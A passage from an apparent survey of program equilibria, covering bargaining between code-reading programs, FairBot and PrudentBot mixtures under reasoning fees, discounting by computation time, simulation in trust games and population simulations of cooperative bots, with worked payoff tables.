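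Armstrong's solution is to replace the minimum with an allowable region, a set of outcomes that the program accepts. The program defects if the outcome is certainly outside its region, and otherwise follows LP's steps. For example, a program could accept only outcomes in which it cooperates at most k times as often as its opponent. With k = 3, this is neLP, since that limit guarantees a payoff of at least 1. With k = 1, the program never accepts cooperating more often than its opponent. The k = 1 region corresponds to the ε-grounded FairBot, which a reply to Armstrong proposed as NicerBot.

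The following results are worked calculations for regions of this kind.

| Player 1's limit k | Player 2's limit k | Possible payoffs | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | from (1, 3.67) through (3, 3) to (3.67, 1) | 0.67 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 | from (1.5, 3.5) through (3, 3) to (3.5, 1.5) | 0.75 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (3, 3) | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | from (1.5, 3.5) to (2.7, 3.1) | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | (1, 1) | 0 |

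The programs reach a Pareto-optimal outcome if their two limits multiply to at least 1, because their regions then overlap. In the last row, each player insists on cooperating less often than the other, so only mutual defection satisfies both. The same happens with the programs that subtract a safety margin.

Armstrong observes that making a program do better against some opponents seems to make it do worse against others. Lowering the limit from 1 to 0.9 raises a program's minimum payoff against CooperateBot from 3 to 3.1, but lowers its payoff against a copy of itself from 3 to 1.

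### Games in which small changes don't help

LP considers only small changes, which is enough in the prisoner's dilemma because slightly more cooperation by both players always helps both. Armstrong shows that LP can fail in a stag hunt, where a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a player who hunts stag alone gets 0.

If both players hunt hare, switching to a small chance of hunting stag makes both worse off. With a probability of 0.1 each, their expected payoffs fall from 3 to 2.74. Raising the probability further helps both only once each hunts stag more than 3/8 of the time. Two LPs can therefore get stuck at a payoff of 3 each.

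Armstrong suggests a variant that keeps raising the probability of hunting stag even while this lowers its payoff. Two copies of it reach 4 each. To get the same result with LP, the variant has to raise this probability as high as 3/4 on its own. Against an opponent that always hunts hare, it then gets 0.75 instead of 3.

### Accepting an unfair deal at a price

Two players with incompatible demands can lose the whole surplus, but a player who accepts every demand can be exploited. As a compromise, Yudkowsky (2013) suggests in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that a player should accept an unfair deal only if it leaves the other player worse off than the fair deal would.

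His example uses a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, which the players repeat for four rounds. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players can read each other's code and make binding agreements.

| Agreement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in every round | 12 | 12 | 1 |
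| Player 2 defects once, otherwise both cooperate | 9 | 14 | 0.875 |
| Compromise | 10 | 11 | 0.625 |
| Both defect in every round | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 considers (12, 12) fair, but player 2 offers only (9, 14). Accepting would give player 1 one point more than mutual defection, which gives (8, 8). But if player 1's program accepts such offers, everyone who reads its code has a reason to make them. If it refuses every offer it considers unfair, it ends up at (8, 8) even with players who honestly have a slightly different idea of fairness.

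Now suppose player 2 thinks that player 1 should get only 11 and player 2 should get 13. (The game actually allows player 2 at most 12⅔ if player 1 gets 11.) Yudkowsky suggests that they could agree on (10, 11). Player 2 gets 11 instead of the 12 from player 1's fair deal, so player 2 gains nothing by claiming a different idea of fairness. Player 1 also gets less than the 11 that player 2 considers fair. The compromise loses three of the eight points of surplus, but refusing to compromise would lose all eight.

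A player could prepare a list of such deals in advance. Yudkowsky's example starts with a fair deal of (100, 100), followed by (98, 99) and (96, 98). Each step is worse for both players, but the player who wrote the list loses more. The other player also has a list, and the two players look for a deal that both can accept. If the deals become too unfair, they fall back on mutual defection.

*How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* (Samin, 2024) describes accepting unfair offers at random, with a probability low enough that the other player does better by offering a fair deal. If player 1 accepts (9, 14) with probability p and both defect otherwise, player 2 expects 8 + 6p, which is less than the 12 from the fair deal as long as p is below 2/3. With p = 0.66, player 2 expects 11.96 and player 1 expects 8.66. Both still do better than the 8 they would each get if player 1 always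 refused.

The method requires rejected offers to be final. In another of Samin's examples, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the proposer wants to keep $9, the other player accepts with a probability just under 5/9, so the proposer expects slightly less than the fair $5. But if the proposer can offer an even split after a rejection, they expect about $7.22. Players in a program game submit their programs only once, but programs that negotiate in several steps could still have this problem.

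Another commenter on Samin's post doubts that such a strategy prevents threats. The player making the demand can also commit to a strategy that ignores what the other player does, hoping the other will give in. Both players have the same reason to commit, and the strategy alone doesn't determine which of them gives in.

### Why the price can't be zero

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong proposed giving each player what the *other* player considers fair. In the earlier example, player 1 would get 11 and player 2 would get 12. Both would do better than at (10, 11), and the surplus share would rise from 0.625 to 0.875.

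But player 2 now gets 12 whatever it claims is fair, so it could claim (9, 14) and reduce player 1's payoff to 9 without lowering its own. Another commenter objects that an indifferent opponent might choose the claim that hurts player 1 most, and that even a slight dislike of player 1 would be reason enough to do so. Yudkowsky's proposal prevents this by reducing a player's own payoff whenever that player makes an unfair claim. The reduction can be very small if the players' programs have few errors.

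The same choice arises with the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose each player thinks that they should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each then considers it fair to get 3.1 and for the other to get 2.7. With allowable regions of k = 0.9, both programs would defect. Suppose each player instead accepts any outcome that gives the other at most 2.7, minus a penalty for every point by which the player's own payoff falls short of 3.1. If the penalty is 0.1 and both end up with u, then

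u = 2.7 − 0.1(3.1 − u),

which gives u ≈ 2.66 and a surplus share of 0.83. Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017) applies the same rule to a prisoner's dilemma with other payoffs, in which the two players obtain 23/30 of the surplus.

The table shows calculations for different penalties. In the last two columns, only player 1 demands 3.1, while player 2 considers (3, 3) fair and uses the same penalty.

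| Penalty per point | Each player's payoff if both demand 3.1 | Surplus share | Payoffs if only player 1 demands 3.1 | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 0.85 | 3, 2.7 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 2.66 | 0.83 | 2.97, 2.69 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.65 | 2.77, 2.53 | 0.83 |

Without a penalty, player 1 gets 3 points whether or not it makes the unfair demand. With a penalty of 0.1, player 1 loses about 0.03 points by making the demand, while the penalty reduces the surplus share by only about 0.01. A larger penalty discourages unfair demands more, but wastes more when players honestly disagree. When the penalty is small, most of the loss comes from the disagreement itself.

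This rule also needs a minimum payoff. With a penalty of 0.1, it would let a player cooperate with DefectBot up to 48% of the time, because DefectBot's payoff would still be low enough to be acceptable. Requiring at least 1 point, as neLP does, prevents this without changing the results in the table.

### Choosing among consistent outcomes

When two programs copy each other's probability of cooperating, as two ProbabilisticFairBots do, any shared probability is consistent. An ordinary reflective oracle could therefore select mutual defection. In *Cooperative Oracles: Introduction* (2017), Garrabrant outlines an oracle that selects a Pareto-optimal outcome from the consistent ones. With this oracle, both programs cooperate with certainty.

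Garrabrant's oracle counts only the preferences of players whose programs depend on each other. If it also counted those of a third party who wanted both players to defect, any increase in cooperation would make that third party worse off, so every outcome would count as Pareto-optimal.

In one bargaining procedure, each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited, and the procedure selects a Pareto-optimal outcome from those that all players consider fair. To guarantee that such an outcome exists, each player needs an acceptable response to anything the others might do, and these responses must change continuously with the others' behaviour.

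The procedure does not always lead to full cooperation. If both players demand 3.1, full cooperation isn't in either player's fair set, so the procedure gives them at most 2.66 each with a penalty of 0.1. Two neLPs have the opposite problem, because they accept so many Pareto-optimal outcomes that the choice among those outcomes is arbitrary. Garrabrant leaves open how players should decide what is fair.

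### Renegotiating after a failure

Players can also recover some of the surplus if their first choices are incompatible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers programs that first work out the result of both following their original plans. If that result is inefficient, each program lists the improvements it would accept, and its list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, the programs choose a Pareto-optimal outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they follow their original plans.

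In their main example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot gives the players payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives 1 and 3, and the third gives 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, both players get 0. Each player might expect the other to give in, and so tell their assistant to insist on the slot they prefer. Renegotiation could then move the players from 0 each to the third slot, where they get 1 each.

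DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, neither player loses anything by using a program that secures at least the payoff from the Pareto-optimal outcome that is worst for them. One assumption is that the other player won't punish a willingness to renegotiate. In the meeting example, each player is guaranteed a payoff of at least 1.

With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, this guarantee is no better than mutual defection. A player's lowest payoff in a Pareto-optimal outcome is 0, which they get by always cooperating with a defector. Even if the players exclude all outcomes that give either of them less than 1, the lowest payoff is still 1, the same as from mutual defection.

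Renegotiation can still help if the players accept more outcomes than they have to. If each accepts any improvement that gives the other at most 2.7, they can move from mutual defection to 2.7 each and recover 85% of the surplus. But if each insists on getting at least 3.1, no outcome is acceptable to both, so both defect.

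## Does cooperation survive when reasoning about the other program is costly?

FairBot may have to search through an enormous number of proofs, but its owner still gets the full 3 points if the search succeeds. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) points out that traditional game theory also leaves computation out of the payoffs, and proposes a general framework for games in which computation lowers a player's payoff. In a program game, even a tiny deduction for computation means that two FairBots are no longer an equilibrium. Players can still cooperate, but they need either a mixture of different programs or programs that cooperate only if the other program's code matches an exact text.

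### A fee for each level of reasoning

Suppose each player pays a fee c for every level of reasoning in their program. CooperateBot and DefectBot do no reasoning, so they pay nothing. FairBot pays c because its proof search is one level. PrudentBot pays 2c because its check involving DefectBot can require a proof about what the opponent can prove, which adds a second level. The results for this fee are worked calculations with the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0.

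Two players who both use FairBot now get 3 − c each. A player who switches to CooperateBot gets 3, because FairBot still cooperates and CooperateBot incurs no fee. Without a fee, the two programs do equally well against FairBot, and they usually survived together in Duclaux and colleagues' simulated populations. Any fee breaks this tie in favour of CooperateBot. But DefectBot is the best reply to both CooperateBot and itself.

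PrudentBot alone doesn't solve the problem, because a player facing it does better with FairBot, which gets the same cooperation for half the fee. If each player must settle on one of the four programs, mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. The same may be true for all modal agents, but this depends on an unproved conjecture that a program that cooperates with an opponent of its own depth also cooperates with some opponent one level shallower.

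Two CliqueBots remain an equilibrium if comparing their texts reduces each player's payoff by no more than 2. With a reduction of c, each player gets 3 − c, while a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. FairBot is more vulnerable because it cooperates with programs that are written differently, including those that skip the reasoning and avoid the reduction. The ε-grounded FairBot has the same weakness if simulation reduces the payoff.

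### A mixture that restores cooperation

Players can restore cooperation without matching texts if they choose their programs at random. Suppose the other player submits CooperateBot with probability x, PrudentBot with probability y and FairBot otherwise. After fees, a player expects:

- 3(1 − y) from CooperateBot, which only PrudentBot exploits
- 3 − c from FairBot, which always achieves mutual cooperation
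- 3 + x − 2c from PrudentBot, which gains an extra point from each CooperateBot
- 1 + 3x from DefectBot, which exploits only CooperateBot.

The first three payoffs are equal when x = c and y = c/3. Players then choose FairBot with the remaining probability, 1 − 4c/3, and each nets 3 − c. DefectBot would get 1 + 3c, which is less as long as c is below one half. No player then gains by choosing differently, so the mixture is an equilibrium among the four programs.

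With a fee of 0.03, players submit CooperateBot 3% of the time, PrudentBot 1% and FairBot 96%.

| Program | Average payoff before the fee | Fee | Average payoff after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2.97 | 0 | 2.97 |
| FairBot | 3 | 0.03 | 2.97 |
| PrudentBot | 3.03 | 0.06 | 2.97 |
| DefectBot | 1.09 | 0 | 1.09 |

The players net 2.97 points each, exactly what two FairBots would have given them. That is 0.03 less than they would get by cooperating without fees. A defection happens only when PrudentBot meets CooperateBot, which is 0.06% of games, and it lowers the two players' combined score by 2 points. The average loss per player is therefore 0.0006 from defection and 0.0294 from fees, 49 times as much. The surplus share is 0.9997 before fees and 0.985 after them.

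In general, each player loses 2c²/3 through defection and c − 2c²/3 in reasoning fees. Halving a small fee therefore roughly halves the loss from fees and cuts the loss from defection to a quarter.

### Why a few PrudentBots are enough

CooperateBot's owner avoids the fee by relying on others to deter defectors, while FairBot's owner pays to deter defectors but relies on others to deter CooperateBots. The players might seem to also need a program that punishes FairBots for this, then one that punishes programs for not punishing FairBots, and so on. Mennen's coin-flip equilibrium did require an infinite series of increasingly strict programs.

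Here the series can stop at PrudentBot, because its gains from exploiting CooperateBots offset the points lost to its second level of reasoning. PrudentBot's owner gives up an extra 0.03 points and gains one point in 3% of games. CooperateBot's owner saves 0.03 points and loses three points in the 1% of games against PrudentBot. If CooperateBots made up more than 3% of the population, PrudentBot would earn more than FairBot, and additional PrudentBots would make CooperateBot less attractive. These incentives alone don't guarantee that a changing population would settle at these proportions.

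A different modal agent might still do better against the mixture. It would need exactly one level of reasoning. The only modal agents without any are CooperateBot and DefectBot, and PrudentBot already gets the most that any program can get from each of the three programs in the mixture. A one-level program could earn more only by exploiting CooperateBot while still cooperating with FairBot. Barasz and colleagues ruled this out for programs that consider only their own match, but a one-level program could also ask how its opponent treats DefectBot. The following argument covers that case too:

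1. Suppose a one-level program X cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. The stronger system PA+1 can prove both facts.
2. Imagine that PA proved its own inconsistency. PA would then prove that FairBot finds every proof it looks for, and so that FairBot cooperates with every program, just as CooperateBot does.
3. X acts only on what PA proves about its opponent's moves. In this imagined case, it would have to treat FairBot and CooperateBot alike.
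4. PA+1 can follow this reasoning, and it knows that X treats the two differently. It could therefore prove that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. But this is equivalent to PA+1 being consistent, which PA+1 can't prove about itself.

X therefore can't exist, and for fees below one half the mixture is an equilibrium among all modal agents.

### What happens when the fee grows

A higher fee makes skipping the reasoning more tempting, so the mixture must contain more PrudentBots to deter CooperateBots, and more CooperateBots to make PrudentBot worth the fee.

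| Fee c | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Each player's net payoff | Lost in fees | Lost through defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 96% | 1% | 2.97 | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 87% | 3% | 2.9 | 0.093 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

At a fee of one half, so many players submit CooperateBot that DefectBot does just as well as the other programs. Above this fee, the mixture is no longer an equilibrium, and no equilibrium among the four programs gives a player more than 3 − 3c, where c is the fee. This is less than 1.5. Above a fee of two thirds, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

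Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every lower fee. For any fee below two thirds, another equilibrium is a mixture of DefectBot and a few FairBots that gives each player just 1 point. With a fee of 0.03, this mixture contains 1.5% FairBots. The good mixture shows that nearly full cooperation is possible even when reasoning carries a fee, but players could still end up in one of the bad equilibria.

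A proof about CooperateBot is much easier to find than one about FairBot, so the fee should arguably depend on the opponent as well as on the program's design. This would make little difference when the fee is small. With a fee of 0.03, charging FairBot and PrudentBot only when they face each other or their own copies would lower CooperateBot's share from 3% to 2.9% and leave each player with a payoff of 2.971.

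### Discounting by computation time

In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2009), Lance Fortnow discounts payoffs for running time instead. If a player's program takes t steps, the player's payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for the technology of the time. The table shows what the 3 points from mutual cooperation would be worth at that δ.

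| Steps | Value of 3 points |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.999997 |
| 1 billion | 2.997 |
| 100 billion | 2.71 |
| 1 trillion | 1.10 |
| 10 trillion | 0.0001 |

A player would rather defect immediately than take more than about 1.1 trillion steps to reach mutual cooperation. A FairBot that tried 10³⁴ texts before finding its proof would leave its owner with almost no payoff.

In this model, a player whose program never stops gets 0. If only one program stops, its owner gets the best payoff its move could have earned, reduced only for the time the program took. A player therefore can't hurt an opponent by submitting a program that never stops, unless the opponent's program waits for it.

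Two FairBots aren't an equilibrium here either, because CooperateBot gets the same cooperation in less time. Fortnow's construction compares texts instead, as Tennenholtz's does. But if the texts differ, the program runs the other one to find its move and answers with the move that hurts the other player most, which in the prisoner's dilemma is always to defect. A player who saves time by submitting CooperateBot therefore gets 0, and no deviation gets a player more than 1.

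The players can also aim for outcomes that need a shared lottery, which their programs run in much the same way as the devices of Kalai and colleagues. Fortnow proves that for any margin of error, the players can get within that margin of every individually rational payoff if δ is close enough to 1. These payoffs include the whole kite of equilibrium payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

These are exact equilibria, even though they only approximate the target payoffs. A small gap is unavoidable because reading the other program's text takes time. There are also more possible lotteries than programs, so some lotteries have no program that produces them exactly.

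Each player must also gain enough from the agreement to pay for the computation. At the corner (1, 11/3) of the kite, player 1 gains nothing over mutual defection and would rather defect immediately. If the programs take a million steps, player 1 needs a target of about 1.000001 instead. Fortnow shows that some games leave no room for such an adjustment:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
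| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without discounting, the players could average (1, 3) by randomizing between Up-Left and Down-Right. But player 1 can get 1 by playing Up immediately and can never get more, so any time spent randomizing lowers player 1's discounted payoff. No equilibrium comes close to (1, 3), however lightly computation time is discounted.

When the players aim for full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, neither program defects, so they lose points only to computation. If the programs take a million steps, each player loses three millionths of a point. If the players aim for payoffs of (1.5, 3.5) instead, together they lose five millionths of a point to computation and a full point to player 2's defections.

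Computation time can reduce payoffs far more in other games. Fortnow's example is chess with payoffs of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. If perfect play requires searching the full game tree, a player would do better to resign immediately. He suggests that discounting fits how people and computers actually play, which is to search a few moves ahead and then estimate the chances of winning.

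### Paying to inspect only one side

A player may also have to pay to inspect an opponent that can't inspect them in return. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this case with a trust game. Alice has $100,000 and can let a company's AI assistant manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first and learn exactly what it will do.

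If the company never defected, Alice would have no reason to pay for a simulation, and the company could then gain by defecting. So in the cooperative equilibrium, the company defects 7% of the time. Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company $25,000. As with the four programs, a bad equilibrium remains, in which the company usually defects and Alice refuses to hire it.

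Alice and the company together gain $8,750 less than the $50,000 they would gain from reliable cooperation. By a worked calculation, simulation accounts for $5,833 of the shortfall. The other $2,917 comes from deals Alice calls off after catching a planned defection. When she trusts blindly and loses her savings, the company gains $50,000 more than she loses, so their total is the same as if it had cooperated.

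Cheaper simulation makes the company defect less, but at any cost up to $20,000, Alice still simulates five times out of six, and the cost of simulation makes up two thirds of the joint loss. The loss from defection therefore falls in proportion to the cost of simulation, whereas in the mixture with PrudentBots it falls in proportion to the square of that cost.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player, simulation can help both players if it takes few enough resources. It wouldn't help in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because defecting would be the simulator's best reply whatever the simulation showed. Simulation can also hurt both players. In one of their examples, two business partners would earn 100 each from a project, but one could easily simulate the other's choice of password and steal the money. The other partner expects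 this and refuses the project.

These results assume that simulation predicts even the AI's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) drops this assumption, so that Alice learns only how likely the AI is to cooperate, and finds that simulation is then useless in the basic trust game. Once Alice has paid for a simulation, she can't get the money back, so she will accept any AI that is just reliable enough to trust. With the payoffs above, that means an AI that cooperates 80% of the time. Trusting such an AI gains her nothing on average, so she would lose the price of the simulation and doesn't buy one.

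Simulation can become useful again if Alice can also trust the AI with only part of her money. In one example, the company mostly submits an AI that cooperates 88.3% of the time and occasionally one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the AI and sometimes trusts it partially without simulating it. If simulation is cheap enough, both sides profit.

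## How much cooperation remains with partial information, learning and programs written by language models?

Alice could find out how likely the AI was to cooperate, but other players may know much less about each other, perhaps only how similar their programs are or which programs the opponent might have submitted. Full or nearly full cooperation can still be an equilibrium, but so can mutual defection, and programs that learn by trial and error often end up defecting.

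### Programs that see only how different they are

A program that reads its opponent's full code must process an input that may be as large as itself, which is a problem for neural networks. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues instead give each program a single number that measures how different the two programs are. A mediator who wants the players to cooperate could supply this number, or the players might see that both programs come from the same code base.

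In the simplest version, each player chooses a threshold. Each player's program receives a number, which is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise drawn separately for each program, and cooperates if that number is no higher than its player's threshold. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 and noise that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If player 1 chooses a threshold of 1/2 and player 2 chooses 3/4, the distance is 1/4. Player 1's program cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, and player 2's cooperates if its noise is at most 1/2. The players' expected payoffs are 2.25 and 1.25, and the surplus share is 0.375.

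If both players choose a threshold of 1, the distance is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate. This is an equilibrium. For example, if player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9, the distance rises to 0.1, so player 1's program cooperates with probability 0.8 and player 2's with probability 0.9. Player 1 gains 0.2 points by cooperating less but loses 0.3 because player 2 also cooperates less. Player 2's program matches half of the change in player 1's cooperation, which is more than the third needed to make cooperation worthwhile with these payoffs.

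Any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, in which both programs cooperate with a probability equal to the threshold. Neither player can do better by changing its program alone. For example, if both thresholds are 0.5, each player gets 2. If player 1 raises its threshold to 0.6, its own program still cooperates half the time, because the greater distance between the programs cancels out the higher threshold. Player 2's program then cooperates only 40% of the time, and player 1's payoff falls to 1.7. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, both programs always defect. The surplus share in equilibrium can therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

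More noise doesn't reduce how often the players can cooperate in this model, because if the noise doubles, they can double their thresholds. But the shape of the noise matters. Oesterheld and colleagues consider noise that can take any value and has a single most likely one, such as normally distributed noise, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. In equilibrium, both players must choose the same threshold, and it can't be higher than the most likely value of the noise. With normally distributed noise, the programs therefore cooperate at most half the time.

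The table shows the highest probability of cooperation in equilibrium for two sets of payoffs. The figure of 0.96 is a worked calculation.

| Payoffs | Noise spread evenly over a fixed range | Normally distributed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so a program needs a high threshold to recognise a copy of itself almost always. With a high threshold, it also cooperates with programs that are quite different. Suppose the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0 and both players choose a threshold at which copies cooperate 98% of the time. Each player's expected payoff is then 2.95. One player could lower its threshold so far that its own program cooperates only 43% of the time, while the other program still cooperates 82% of the time. This would raise the deviating player's expected payoff to 3.03, so the original pair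 is not an equilibrium. The highest cooperation rate that avoids this problem is about 96%, which gives each player an expected payoff of 2.91.

Different measures of similarity support different outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that each individually rational outcome the players can produce by randomising separately is an equilibrium under some measure. Their proof uses a measure that is 0 if both players submit the planned programs and 1 otherwise, which works much like the text comparison in Tennenholtz's programs.

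More natural measures rule out some unfair outcomes. Suppose the measure treats the players alike, is lowest for copies, and reveals little about programs that are very different. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in games like this prisoner's dilemma, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players must then give them equal payoffs. Otherwise, the player with the lower payoff could do better by copying the other's program. This excludes payoffs such as 1.5 and 3.5, but the players can still end up in an equilibrium where their payoffs are equal and low.

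### Eight programs that know their opponent

Duclaux and colleagues study a different kind of partial information, in which a program knows only how likely its opponent is to be each of eight programs. They first work out what happens when the programs know exactly whom they face. Four of the eight are CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and CUPOD. The other four simulate the opponent against test programs:

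- TitForTatBot copies the opponent's move against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's move.

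The table gives the payoff of the program named at the start of each row, converted to the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **DBot** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
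| **OBot** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **EBot** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **CUPOD** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified these outcomes for all sufficiently large limits on proof length, except in FairBot's games against DBot and EBot. DBot cooperates with FairBot because FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot would have to prove that this search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within its limit. The table shows the outcomes if it doesn't. If it does, both games end in mutual cooperation.

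If all eight programs are equally common, FairBot gets the highest average payoff, 2.875, followed by TitForTatBot with 2.625. The average over all programs is only 2.03, which is a surplus share of 0.52.

Duclaux and colleagues find that the equilibria among these programs fall into three groups:

| Programs that the players use | Payoff for each player | Both cooperate | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
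| FairBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 3 | always | 1 |
| CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 2.5 | 61% of games | 0.75 |
| DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 1 | never | 0 |

In the second group, the surplus share is higher than the rate of mutual cooperation because a game in which only one player cooperates still produces half the surplus. In every equilibrium in the first group, each player uses FairBot with a probability of at least 1/9, because otherwise OBot or DefectBot would do better than the programs in the mixture.

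### Which programs spread

Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations, each with randomly chosen starting proportions of the eight programs, to find out which equilibrium a population might reach. They used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in games. Programs meet at random, and a program becomes more common if its payoff is above the population's average and less common if it is below.

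All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection is also an equilibrium. FairBot survived in every population and made up at least 15% of each final population. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived in 955 populations. These three programs always cooperate with each other, so none has an advantage once the other programs have disappeared.

The result depends somewhat on which programs are available. One variant adds two "troll" programs, each designed to defect against one particular opponent. One cooperates with DefectBot but defects against FairBot, so DefectBot gets 4 points and FairBot only 1. In this variant, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation, and nearly all the others were still defecting at the end of the simulation. With the original eight programs, 95.9% reached full cooperation, assuming FairBot can find the proofs it needs to cooperate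 with DBot and EBot.

### Drift towards CooperateBot

Replicator dynamics leave out chance. Real populations are finite, and players might switch by chance between two equally successful programs. CooperateBots can spread among FairBots this way, because both programs get 3 points in every game.

This eventually allows DefectBots to spread. If a fraction x of the population are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots, a newly arrived DefectBot gets an average of 1 + 3x, which is more than 3 once x exceeds two thirds.

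A worked calculation with replicator dynamics shows what happens next. Each row starts with CooperateBots, FairBots and a very small number of DefectBots.

| CooperateBots at the start | FairBots at the start | Highest share of DefectBots | CooperateBots at the end | FairBots at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | no increase | 60% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 18% | 45% | 55% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | 10% | 90% |
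| 99% | 1% | 99% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The DefectBots always die out eventually. They exploit only CooperateBots, so their payoffs fall as the CooperateBots disappear, while FairBots keep cooperating with each other. The share of FairBots never falls during this process, because their payoff is never below the population's average. Cooperation therefore recovers, but a population that had drifted to 99% CooperateBots temporarily loses almost all of its surplus.

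The recovery requires some FairBots to remain. In a finite population, drift could eliminate them all, and DefectBots could then take over permanently.

PrudentBots could prevent this drift by exploiting CooperateBots, if they still work when proof length is limited. Duclaux and colleagues construct a PrudentBot with such a limit. It cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy if the necessary proofs fit within the limit, and otherwise defects against both.

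### Programs that are unsure whom they face

Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency extends TauDupocBot's rule to all eight programs. Each program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, the caution parameter.

The probabilities are higher for programs that more closely resemble the one the opponent actually submitted. The study uses a behavioural measure of resemblance, which counts how many of the eight opponents two programs treat differently, and a syntactic measure, which compares the structure of their code.

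For example, FairBot and DefectBot behave differently against only three of the eight opponents, whereas FairBot and CooperateBot differ against five. A program with imprecise information about FairBot may therefore be more likely to mistake it for DefectBot than for CooperateBot. Suppose that each difference divides a program's probability by e, or about 2.7. A program that faces FairBot then assigns a probability of 67% to FairBot, 9% each to TitForTatBot, OBot and CUPOD, and 3% to DefectBot. If that program is also a FairBot, the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with add up to 77%, so it cooperates if α is 0.7 but defects if α is 0.8.

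To compare the two measures, Duclaux and colleagues define the transparency level as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes on average. At level 0, the information reveals nothing about the opponent, and at level 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. At level 0.5, the remaining uncertainty is about the same as with 2.8 equally likely opponents instead of eight.

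The table gives the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution α | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under replicator dynamics, every simulated population at or above these levels reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of the behavioural measure. There, populations kept cycling between different programs, and both players cooperated in about 20% of games on average.

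Averaging over the six values of α gives the following rates of mutual cooperation, both in the best equilibrium and in the simulated populations.

| Transparency level | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 67% |
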